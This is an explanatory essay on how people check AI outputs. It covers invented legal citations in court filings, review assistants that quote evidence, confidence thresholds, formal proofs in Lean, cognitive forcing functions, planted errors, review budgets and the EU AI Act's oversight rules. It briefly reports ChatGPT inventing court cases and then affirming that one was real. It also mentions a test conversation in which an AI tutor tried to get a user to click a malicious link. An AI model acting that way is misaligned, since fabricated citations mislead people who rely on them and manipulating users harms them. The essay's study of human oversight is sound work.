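Some checks are so quick that effort can't explain why people skip them. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and a chatbot may invent one, with a name, date and reference number. Searching for the case in a legal database takes about a minute.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited decisions that did not exist. According to Judge Kevin Castel's 2023 opinion, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. When he couldn't find the case elsewhere, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. It had not occurred to him that the chatbot could make up a case. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine on him, a colleague and their firm.

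The rule that compares the cost of a check with its benefit explains part of this. For a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour, a one-minute search costs $5. With a $5,000 fine at stake, the search is worthwhile if there is more than one chance in a thousand that the cited case is invented. A lawyer who puts the chance at zero has no reason to search, however little it costs. This example is therefore consistent with the economic account, but it refutes the simpler idea that people check whatever is easy to check.

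The same belief undermined the lawyer's check. Asking ChatGPT about its own answer brought in no outside evidence, so it could not verify the answer. The failed search did provide outside evidence, but the lawyer explained it away. In signal detection terms, his threshold for rejecting the answer was so high that even failing to find a case did not meet it.

Colleagues can pass on an error without knowing that an AI was involved. In a 2025 lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its citations into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, discovered the problem when he looked up citations that had interested him. He ordered the firms to pay about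 $31,000.

Before the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about AI-invented material. The count doesn't measure how often lawyers skip the check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained only real cases. But it does show that the New York case was not isolated and that publicity and fines did not end the problem.

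The database probably overrepresents invented cases, because courts are likely to hear about a larger share of them than of real cases that are misdescribed. An opposing lawyer can expose an invented case with the same one-minute search that the brief's author skipped. Discovering that a real case doesn't support the argument requires reading the decision and comparing it with the brief, which can take an hour.

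## Making outputs cheaper to check

A link to the paragraph of the decision that supposedly supports the argument could cut that hour to a few minutes. In the search model, halving the time needed to find an error also halves the share of outputs that pass review with an error, as long as the reviewer was already checking. Designers have tried to save reviewers time by pointing them to evidence, splitting up judgements, stating how confident the AI is, and having a computer do the check.

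### Pointing to the evidence

If someone who is sued doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment, ruling for the other side without a trial. Nobody argues the defendant's case, so court staff have to find any faults in the paperwork. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case, and a case file averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

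They built an assistant that checks the legal requirements one at a time. For each, the reviewer sees a verdict ("satisfied" or "not satisfied"), a short explanation, and quotes that link to the pages they came from. Before writing the explanation, the software searches the case file for every quote and discards any it can't find, so the quotes are real even when the verdict is wrong.

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time per requirement by 26%, from about 49 seconds to 37.

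| Requirement | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim not too old | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
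| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The two smallest time savings could be due to chance, and they were on the requirements where one would expect pointing to a quote to help least. Proof of agreement is usually in one predictable place, so the reviewer has little searching to do, and tracing the owners of a debt takes reasoning that a quote doesn't replace. The four largest savings were on requirements where the reviewer has to search many pages for a particular fact.

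Most of the gain in accuracy came from accepting requirements that were met, rather than from catching defects. By a rough calculation from the reported rates, students with the assistant made about 76 more correct judgements, out of 1,428, than students without it. Only about 8 of these were extra defects caught. In the other 68, the assistant's users accepted a met requirement that unaided students had rejected, perhaps because they hadn't found the evidence. A quote settles that kind of doubt at once. When the evidence doesn't exist, the assistant has nothing to quote, and the reviewer must either search the file or believe the assistant.

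The experiment also can't separate the effect of the quotes from the effect of the verdicts, because no group saw quotes alone. A student who copied every verdict would have been right about 93% of the time, one percentage point below the assisted students. Worledge and colleagues do describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This fits the finding that people caught more errors when shown passages than when shown an AI's explanation.

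Pointing users to what they should check fails when the software looks in the wrong place. In an early version of Lee and colleagues' food-science tool, a user asked why spinach is good for gout. The software recognised "gout" but not "spinach", so it never searched for spinach. The only sign of the error was a row missing from a table of search terms.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

An analyst could check the loan conclusion by answering five small questions, such as how much cash the supplier reported in its last quarterly filing. Each takes a minute or two, and the analyst doesn't have to keep all the amounts in mind at once.

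*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this kind of help on the same 122 questions as the two candidate answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, split each question into about nine parts, answered them all, and stated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about one in five, and could correct its answers to the rest. The AI then combined the answers to the parts into a final answer.

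| Share of answers that were right | Where the AI alone was right | Where the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The smaller questions avoided the lopsided pattern of the candidate answers only because they didn't help in either case. The paper attributes the difference to people not seeing the model's answers. However, it describes a screen that showed the AI's proposed answer beside each part, so the only answer people didn't see was the one to the whole question.

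The averages combine tasks with very different results, although the numbers of questions are small. The method helped on factual questions that require several lookups in sequence, where groups of three people got 11 of 20 right instead of 9. On graduate-level science questions, which require weighing several constraints at once, the score fell from 6 of 12 to 1 of 12. On some of these, the AI answered every part with at least 90% confidence and passed nothing to a person, but was wrong.

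The worst results came from 17 conversations in which people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. People judged 9 correctly without help and none correctly with the smaller questions. In one conversation, a gardening tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link. The AI that split up the task wrote ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

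Someone therefore has to check that no parts are missing, as well as checking each part. If none of the five questions about the supplier covers early repayment, an analyst can answer them all correctly and still approve a false conclusion. Someone also has to check how the answers are combined, which the AI did here after the people had finished.

### Stating confidence

If each AI output comes with a confidence level, a reviewer can check the doubtful ones and skip the rest. This saves work only if the confidence levels have been compared with actual results. Suppose a company checks 1,000 of the AI's figures and finds 50 errors, distributed as follows.

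| Stated confidence | Figures | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 3 |
| 95% | 300 | 12 |
| 80% | 200 | 35 |

If the company will tolerate errors in 1% of all figures, or 10 here, reviewers can skip the top group, which lets 3 errors through. Skipping the second group as well would let 15 through. So they should check everything below 99%, which is half the figures.

The AI in this example is roughly calibrated, meaning that outputs with a stated confidence of 95% are right about 95% of the time. But an AI that stated 95% for all 1,000 figures would be perfectly calibrated, since 950 are right, and reviewers would have no idea which to check. They need discrimination, which means that right outputs tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. If the AI had labelled the three groups 70%, 60% and 50%, the labels would be badly calibrated, but reviewers could still use the sample to draw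 the line below the first group. Adjusting the labels can't help reviewers tell the groups apart if the AI gives them all the same confidence.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) applied this procedure to financial paperwork, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling an account. Four AI models did the tasks with plain instructions, and again with instructions to cite a passage and state a confidence for every item. Ahuja used half of the cases to choose each confidence threshold, aiming to let through errors in at most 1% of items, and tested it on the other half. With citations and confidence, the share of items needing review fell from 100% to 49%. The error limit held in 17 of 20 combinations of task and model.

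Testing on new cases matters because a threshold chosen with hindsight looks better than it is. Ahuja's would have suggested reviewing only 40%.

The 100% for plain instructions comes partly from Ahuja's assumption that a reviewer who can't rank the items must check them all. Items produced with plain instructions were wrong 3.8% of the time. If the 1% limit applies to all items, a reviewer who caught every error they looked at could have skipped a random quarter of the items and stayed within the limit on average. The real saving from stated confidence may therefore be closer to a third than a half. No people took part, so the calculation leaves out the mistakes reviewers make on the items they check. Most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones.

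Discrimination varied greatly between tasks. It can be measured by how often a randomly chosen right item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Ahuja's figure was 52% for summaries of real company filings. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* reports about 81% on a mixed set of questions but close to 50% on conversations that might involve deception. In one group of these conversations, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining confident, so a reviewer who skipped its confident answers would have missed many errors.

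A threshold is therefore safe only for the kind of work it was tested on. A company that switches to a new model or starts using longer contracts has to check a new sample, and estimating a low error rate takes hundreds of outputs.

### Software tests and formal proof

A programmer who receives code from an AI can run tests, which feed the program chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The programmer can then see which cases pass without tracing them by hand. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. A program that calculates interest correctly for twenty sample loans may still fail on one that is repaid early.

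A proof can cover every possible input. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". Lean is a language for writing such proofs so that a computer can check each step. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon Web Services uses it for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of it. They then ran the model and the real software on the same inputs and compared the results. The proof covers the model completely, but the evidence that the real software matches the model still comes from tests.

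In mathematics there is no separate product to compare, so a computer can do almost the whole check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and reading it at ten seconds per line would take more than 23 working years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another in just over three.

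The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The certification depends on the formal statement expressing the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiling, the code proving that exact statement, and the proof being valid. Computers established the last three, but experts in Lean and number theory had to establish the first by reading the statement.

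### What is left for people to read

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. Put into words, the formal statement is

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean takes two lines, and stating the five theorems in the release takes about twenty. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Without the clause that excludes negative even numbers, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2.

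The last exception, *s* ≠ 1, shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib sets it to about −0.977 there. Loeffler and Stoll wrote the formal definition and describe their work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). According to Artificial Wasteland, Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked the exception, and two other mathematicians noticed the problem. The omission turned out to make no difference because the assigned value isn't 0. If it had been 0, that version would have been trivially false.

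A mistake in stating a theorem is less dangerous when it makes the statement false, because nobody can prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts the two lines as well-formed, but they also allow zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any attempt at a proof would fail and expose the mistake.

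There is no such warning when a statement is true but weaker than the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the computer had checked the main result.

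Reading the statement can also be slow. Experts had already examined the zeta function's definition in Mathlib, but the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

The checking programs can contain errors too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people using AI found a spate of bugs in Lean's checker and other checkers during 2026. In response, Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used it alongside several others written independently.

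Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a computer's approval of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a readable guide to the argument. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

A spreadsheet can instantly check the arithmetic behind the loan conclusion in the supplier brief, but the analyst still has to decide whether the formula captures what "can repay without borrowing again" means. For example, the formula might count cash that the supplier has already promised to spend on the new factory.

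### When the helper gives a verdict

Many of these aids also give the reviewer a new verdict to accept, such as "satisfied", "99% confident" or "all tests passed". Suppose an analyst working alone catches 60% of errors and a checking program catches 50%. If the analyst still checks everything, and the two miss errors independently, together they catch 80%. If the analyst checks only what the program flags, they catch at most 50%, less than the analyst would catch alone.

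Their misses may not be independent, especially if the helper is an AI that tends to overlook the same things as the first one. Ahuja also tried having each model reread its work against the source and correct it. This nearly doubled the running time and did not detectably improve accuracy. The share of items needing review fell from 49% to 44%, but errors exceeded the limit in 4 of 20 combinations instead of 3.

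Ahuja's own answer key contained an error that placed a client in the wrong regulatory category. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third seemed perfect because it had made the same mistake. The study's data passed every automated check. Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

With the court assistant, students caught most of the wrong verdicts, but they also accepted some that unaided students had rejected. Worledge and colleagues warn that reliance could change over weeks or months of use, and they plan a year-long study at the court.

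One precaution is to show the evidence before the AI's answer. Lee and colleagues designed their tool this way after a trial with five people, some of whom fixated on the AI's answer or trusted the evidence too readily because it came in neat tables. Food scientists who used the finished tool did look through the evidence first, but that trial had six users and no comparison group, so it can't show whether they caught more errors this way.

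## Getting outputs checked when checking stays expensive

Showing reviewers the evidence before the AI's answer can get them thinking before they have an answer to accept, though it doesn't shorten the check. Organisations need measures like this for outputs such as the loan conclusion, where links save some searching but the analyst still has an hour of reading and reasoning to do.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

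A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person reason about the decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, citing examples such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three forcing functions with AI advice. They analyzed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

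Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced one of three forcing functions: they had to make a choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

| Meals on which the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient |
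|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing function | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance by a quarter, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without. People with forcing functions did much better when the AI was wrong, so they probably did worse when it was right. By a rough calculation, they chose correctly on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The loss could be due to chance, but a feature that makes people doubt bad advice could plausibly make them doubt good advice too. If both effects are real and stay the same with other AIs, forcing functions improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21%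 of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they would prevent one mistake in 100 decisions and cause about five. They could still be worthwhile if accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding thought. This was true for choosing the best replacement, the harder part of the task, but both groups got much better at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient when the AI was wrong. Their success rates rose from 8% to 29% for people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% for the rest. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked least, so if a company lets its staff choose, they may pick the designs with which they catch the fewest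 errors.

Answering first takes little effort when the task is to look at a plate of food, but for the loan conclusion, the analyst would have to do the AI's work by hand. The analyst could commit to something smaller, such as a written list of facts that would prove the conclusion wrong, but we can't infer much from the meal experiment about whether that would help.

Another approach is to show only part of the AI's explanation, so that people must work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong et al., 2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In the path task, a full explanation probably let people see the error directly, as the highlighted mazes did, so hiding part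 of it removed some of the evidence. Withholding an explanation makes more sense when the explanation would persuade people without helping them check the output.

Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most tests have lasted a single session. A reviewer who sees the same prompt every day may learn to click through it.

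### Warnings and accountability

Warning people to check an AI's output takes almost no effort. In a recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people, most of them psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard rated two applicants too high and one too low. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group read neither message.

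For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of applicant details, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second job, it spent about twice as long as the control group on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But the dashboard's errors were visible only on the applicants' profile pages, so this extra checking could not reveal them. The group told of its responsibility did not clearly check more than the control group.

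Neither message measurably improved the selections. All three groups chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The warned group still rated its own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7 in the control group. A warning can therefore raise reviewers' confidence without improving their decisions.

Kupfer and colleagues cite a more encouraging result on accountability, from a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. The students in the recruitment experiment had little to lose from a bad choice, which may explain why the results differed. Hondrich and Ruschemeier suggest that accountability can lead people either to check or to concentrate on making their decision look good. They cite a meta-analysis in which accountability for the process worked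 better on easier tasks and accountability for the outcome worked better on harder ones. But outcomes are slow to show whether something like the loan conclusion was right.

Professionals who expect to answer for mistakes sometimes check AI outputs thoroughly, but they still have to find the time and energy to do it. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software engineers describe verifying and justifying AI outputs because they are accountable for them. One engineer reads the results line by line and finds the work harder than before.

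*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated materials for a university course, recommends that a named tutor check the materials and that the university count the checking in the tutor's workload. It also recommends logging how long the tutor spends on each item and what they change. A log can show that a tutor has started checking less, but a tutor can spend ten minutes on an item and still miss a mistake.

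### Planted errors

An organisation can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors in some outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors, and reviewers missed about 20. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would put the total number of real errors between about 37 and 83.

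Planted errors also give reviewers feedback they rarely get from real ones, because the organisation can tell them the same day that they missed one. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments in process control in which people who experienced a system's errors during training later relied on it less. Planting errors also makes errors more common, so reviewers should miss a smaller share of them.

Planted errors can also keep reviewers vigilant more cheaply than a bonus for every correct brief. Suppose a company plants an error in 5% of briefs and pays $100 for each one caught. It then pays an average of $5 per brief, which is enough to make a check that takes $5 of effort worthwhile, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. Reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and the company must penalize false alarms, or reviewers would flag everything. The company also has to remove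 the planted errors before anyone uses the briefs.

The catch rate applies only to the kinds of error planted. If a company plants wrong revenue figures, it learns little about how well its analysts check loan conclusions. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) tested 20 participants on two kinds of defect in an AI-assisted data analysis. Five defects were visible in the text, and participants could detect the other three only by comparing a claim with its evidence. Reporting a separate catch rate for each kind would show whether reviewers check claims or only read them.

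Reviewers can also run checks that could not have exposed the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI writing code. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

### A second reviewer

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. Litvak had created the seven errors they all missed by deleting information from a paper. Adding reviewers may therefore do little to reveal an omission, such as a brief that leaves out an early-repayment clause. Litvak did not count false alarms, which someone would have to investigate, so the total work involved in pooling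 the systems is unknown.

Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily help. In a flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues cite, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Crew members see the same automated advice, and each may assume that the other has checked it. A second analyst who knows that a colleague has approved the loan conclusion could defer to the colleague as well as to the AI, so the second analyst should check the conclusion without knowing the colleague's verdict.

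A second reviewer also uses time that the first could have spent. In the search model, two people who each spend 10 minutes miss this share of errors:

e^(−10/*k*) × e^(−10/*k*) = e^(−20/*k*)

One person who spends 20 minutes misses the same share. Dividing the work between two reviewers helps only if they differ in what they know or where they look, or if one person would get tired doing it all. For the loan conclusion, an analyst and a lawyer would probably catch more than two analysts would.

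### Sampling by risk

When reviewers can't check everything, they can start with the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two ways of doing this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. One policy uses only risk scores to choose which cases to review, and the other combines the scores with AI flags for possible errors. Where both policies reached the target, using risk scores alone cost a median of 3.5 times as much as the combined policy if an ordinary check took 5 minutes per category of information, and 14 times as much if it took 20 minutes.

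Risk scores alone still cost 3 times as much even when the simulated reviewers knew which cases contained errors. Those reviewers still had to find the error within each case, and a good pointer to its location saves more when checks take longer. The simulation uses assumed values for how long checks take and how often reviewers correct an error, so real savings could be much smaller.

An organisation that checks only high-risk outputs also won't know about errors in the rest. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) notes that past decisions affect which outcomes an organisation observes, and relies on randomised audits for evidence about when automation is safe. An organisation could do the same by checking a random sample of the outputs it rates as low-risk. If 60 thorough checks found no errors, the error rate in that group would probably be below 5%.

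### Sixty minutes for twenty outputs

Suppose an analyst has 60 minutes to review 20 conclusions. Eighteen take 3 minutes each to check, and two, including the loan conclusion, take 30 minutes each, so checking them all would take 114 minutes. A completed check always finds any error, but an incomplete check finds none. Each conclusion that takes 3 minutes to check has a 5% chance of being wrong, and missing the error wastes 60 minutes later. Each one that takes 30 minutes has a 20% chance, and missing the error wastes 600 minutes.

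| Policy | Checked | Accepted unchecked | Average number of errors accepted | Average later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each | 18 quick | 2 slow | 0.4 | 240 minutes |
| Most harm avoided per minute first | 2 slow | 18 quick | 0.9 | 54 minutes |
| Quick ones first, accept only what is checked | 18 quick | None | 0 | Cost of doing without 2 conclusions |

If the analyst divides the time equally, each conclusion gets 3 minutes. This is enough for the quick ones, but the two slow ones pass without a real check, even though the analyst's records would show that every output received attention.

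Each minute spent checking conclusions that are slow to check avoids an average of 4 minutes of harm, compared with 1 minute for quick ones. An analyst who starts with the slow conclusions therefore prevents much more harm than one who starts with the quick ones, despite accepting 69% of the errors instead of 31%. A manager who looked only at the overreliance rate would wrongly choose to have the quick ones checked first.

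The chance of error alone is also a poor guide. If a missed error in a slow conclusion wasted only 120 minutes, checking that conclusion would save 0.8 minutes per minute spent, and the analyst should start with the quick conclusions, even though they are a quarter as likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of error, whether the reviewer can fix it, its impact and the effort review takes. In its benchmark, ranking by all four left less exposure to errors after review than ranking by the chance of error alone, but the result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

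Refusing to accept unchecked outputs prevents all the errors in the example, but it also gives up two conclusions that are probably right. It is the best of the three policies if the loss from doing without each one is equivalent to less than 27 minutes. If the loss is equivalent to 100 minutes, the rule is still better than equal time but worse than checking the slow conclusions first. The purchasing manager might lose little by signing a one-year contract instead of a three-year one, but a doctor in an emergency may have no safe way to wait. The rule also gives reviewers a reason to call a quick glance a check, so the organisation has to define what a check involves.

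Naito expresses the underlying limit as an inequality. Proper review is possible only if

number of outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewer time available

In the example, the left side is 114 minutes and the right side is 60. Organisations that ignore the limit get more lenient reviews. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. An organisation can get back within the limit by hiring reviewers or asking the AI for fewer outputs.

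### The verification burden

Proper checking can use up much of the time AI saves. If AI cuts the time an analyst spends drafting a brief from four hours to ten minutes, but checking it takes three hours, the analyst saves 50 minutes. In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh calls this work the verification burden. Checking takes time and mental effort, and people find it hard to stay motivated because they often find nothing wrong. Feigh also cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work.

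*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed users of generative AI and found almost no correlation (0.008) between how much time they thought it saved them and how much they thought their output had changed. This doesn't show that checking used up the saved time, because people may have spent it on other work or leisure. The estimates may also be wrong, since developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

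*AI Debt* describes how using AI can save one worker time but leave checking and rework to somebody else. It argues that organisations should measure the whole workflow instead of each user's time savings. Its proposals include rules about when work counts as finished and rights for the people who receive it. If the purchasing manager had to send back any brief without a record of checks, the analyst could no longer save an hour by passing on the risk of errors.

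An AI's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much review its outputs need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's outputs and 29.6% of the second's. If each review takes ten minutes, the first system needs 16 more hours of review per 1,000 outputs.

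People often check less when time runs short. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied hackathons, events where teams build software against a deadline. Participants preferred to have AI write code in small pieces they could review, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. The study recommends planning time for verification from the start.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

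The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the systems' providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for checking or a maximum share of errors that overseers may miss.

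The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and education. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

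*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that Article 14 makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although deployers, the organisations that use the systems, control many of its causes, such as workload. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, but Article 14 does not require them to make those people aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat their duty as a simple notice to users. The warning in the recruitment experiment increased some checking but did not measurably improve decisions, which supports that concern. Laux and Ruschemeier want the law to require measures that actually reduce automation bias, but caution that such measures could make overseers reject too many correct outputs.

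A regulator would also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess this. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove because the correct decision is often unknown. Testers could plant errors, since they would then know the right answer, but this would work better for a misread qualification than for a judgement about which applicant would be the better manager.

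Hondrich and Ruschemeier propose that human involvement should count as meaningful only if the person can verify the AI's output. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, but it regulates AI advice much less strictly when a person makes the final decision. A person who can't realistically check the advice takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Hondrich and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers could require assessments before a system is used, different levels of review, or rotation of reviewers.
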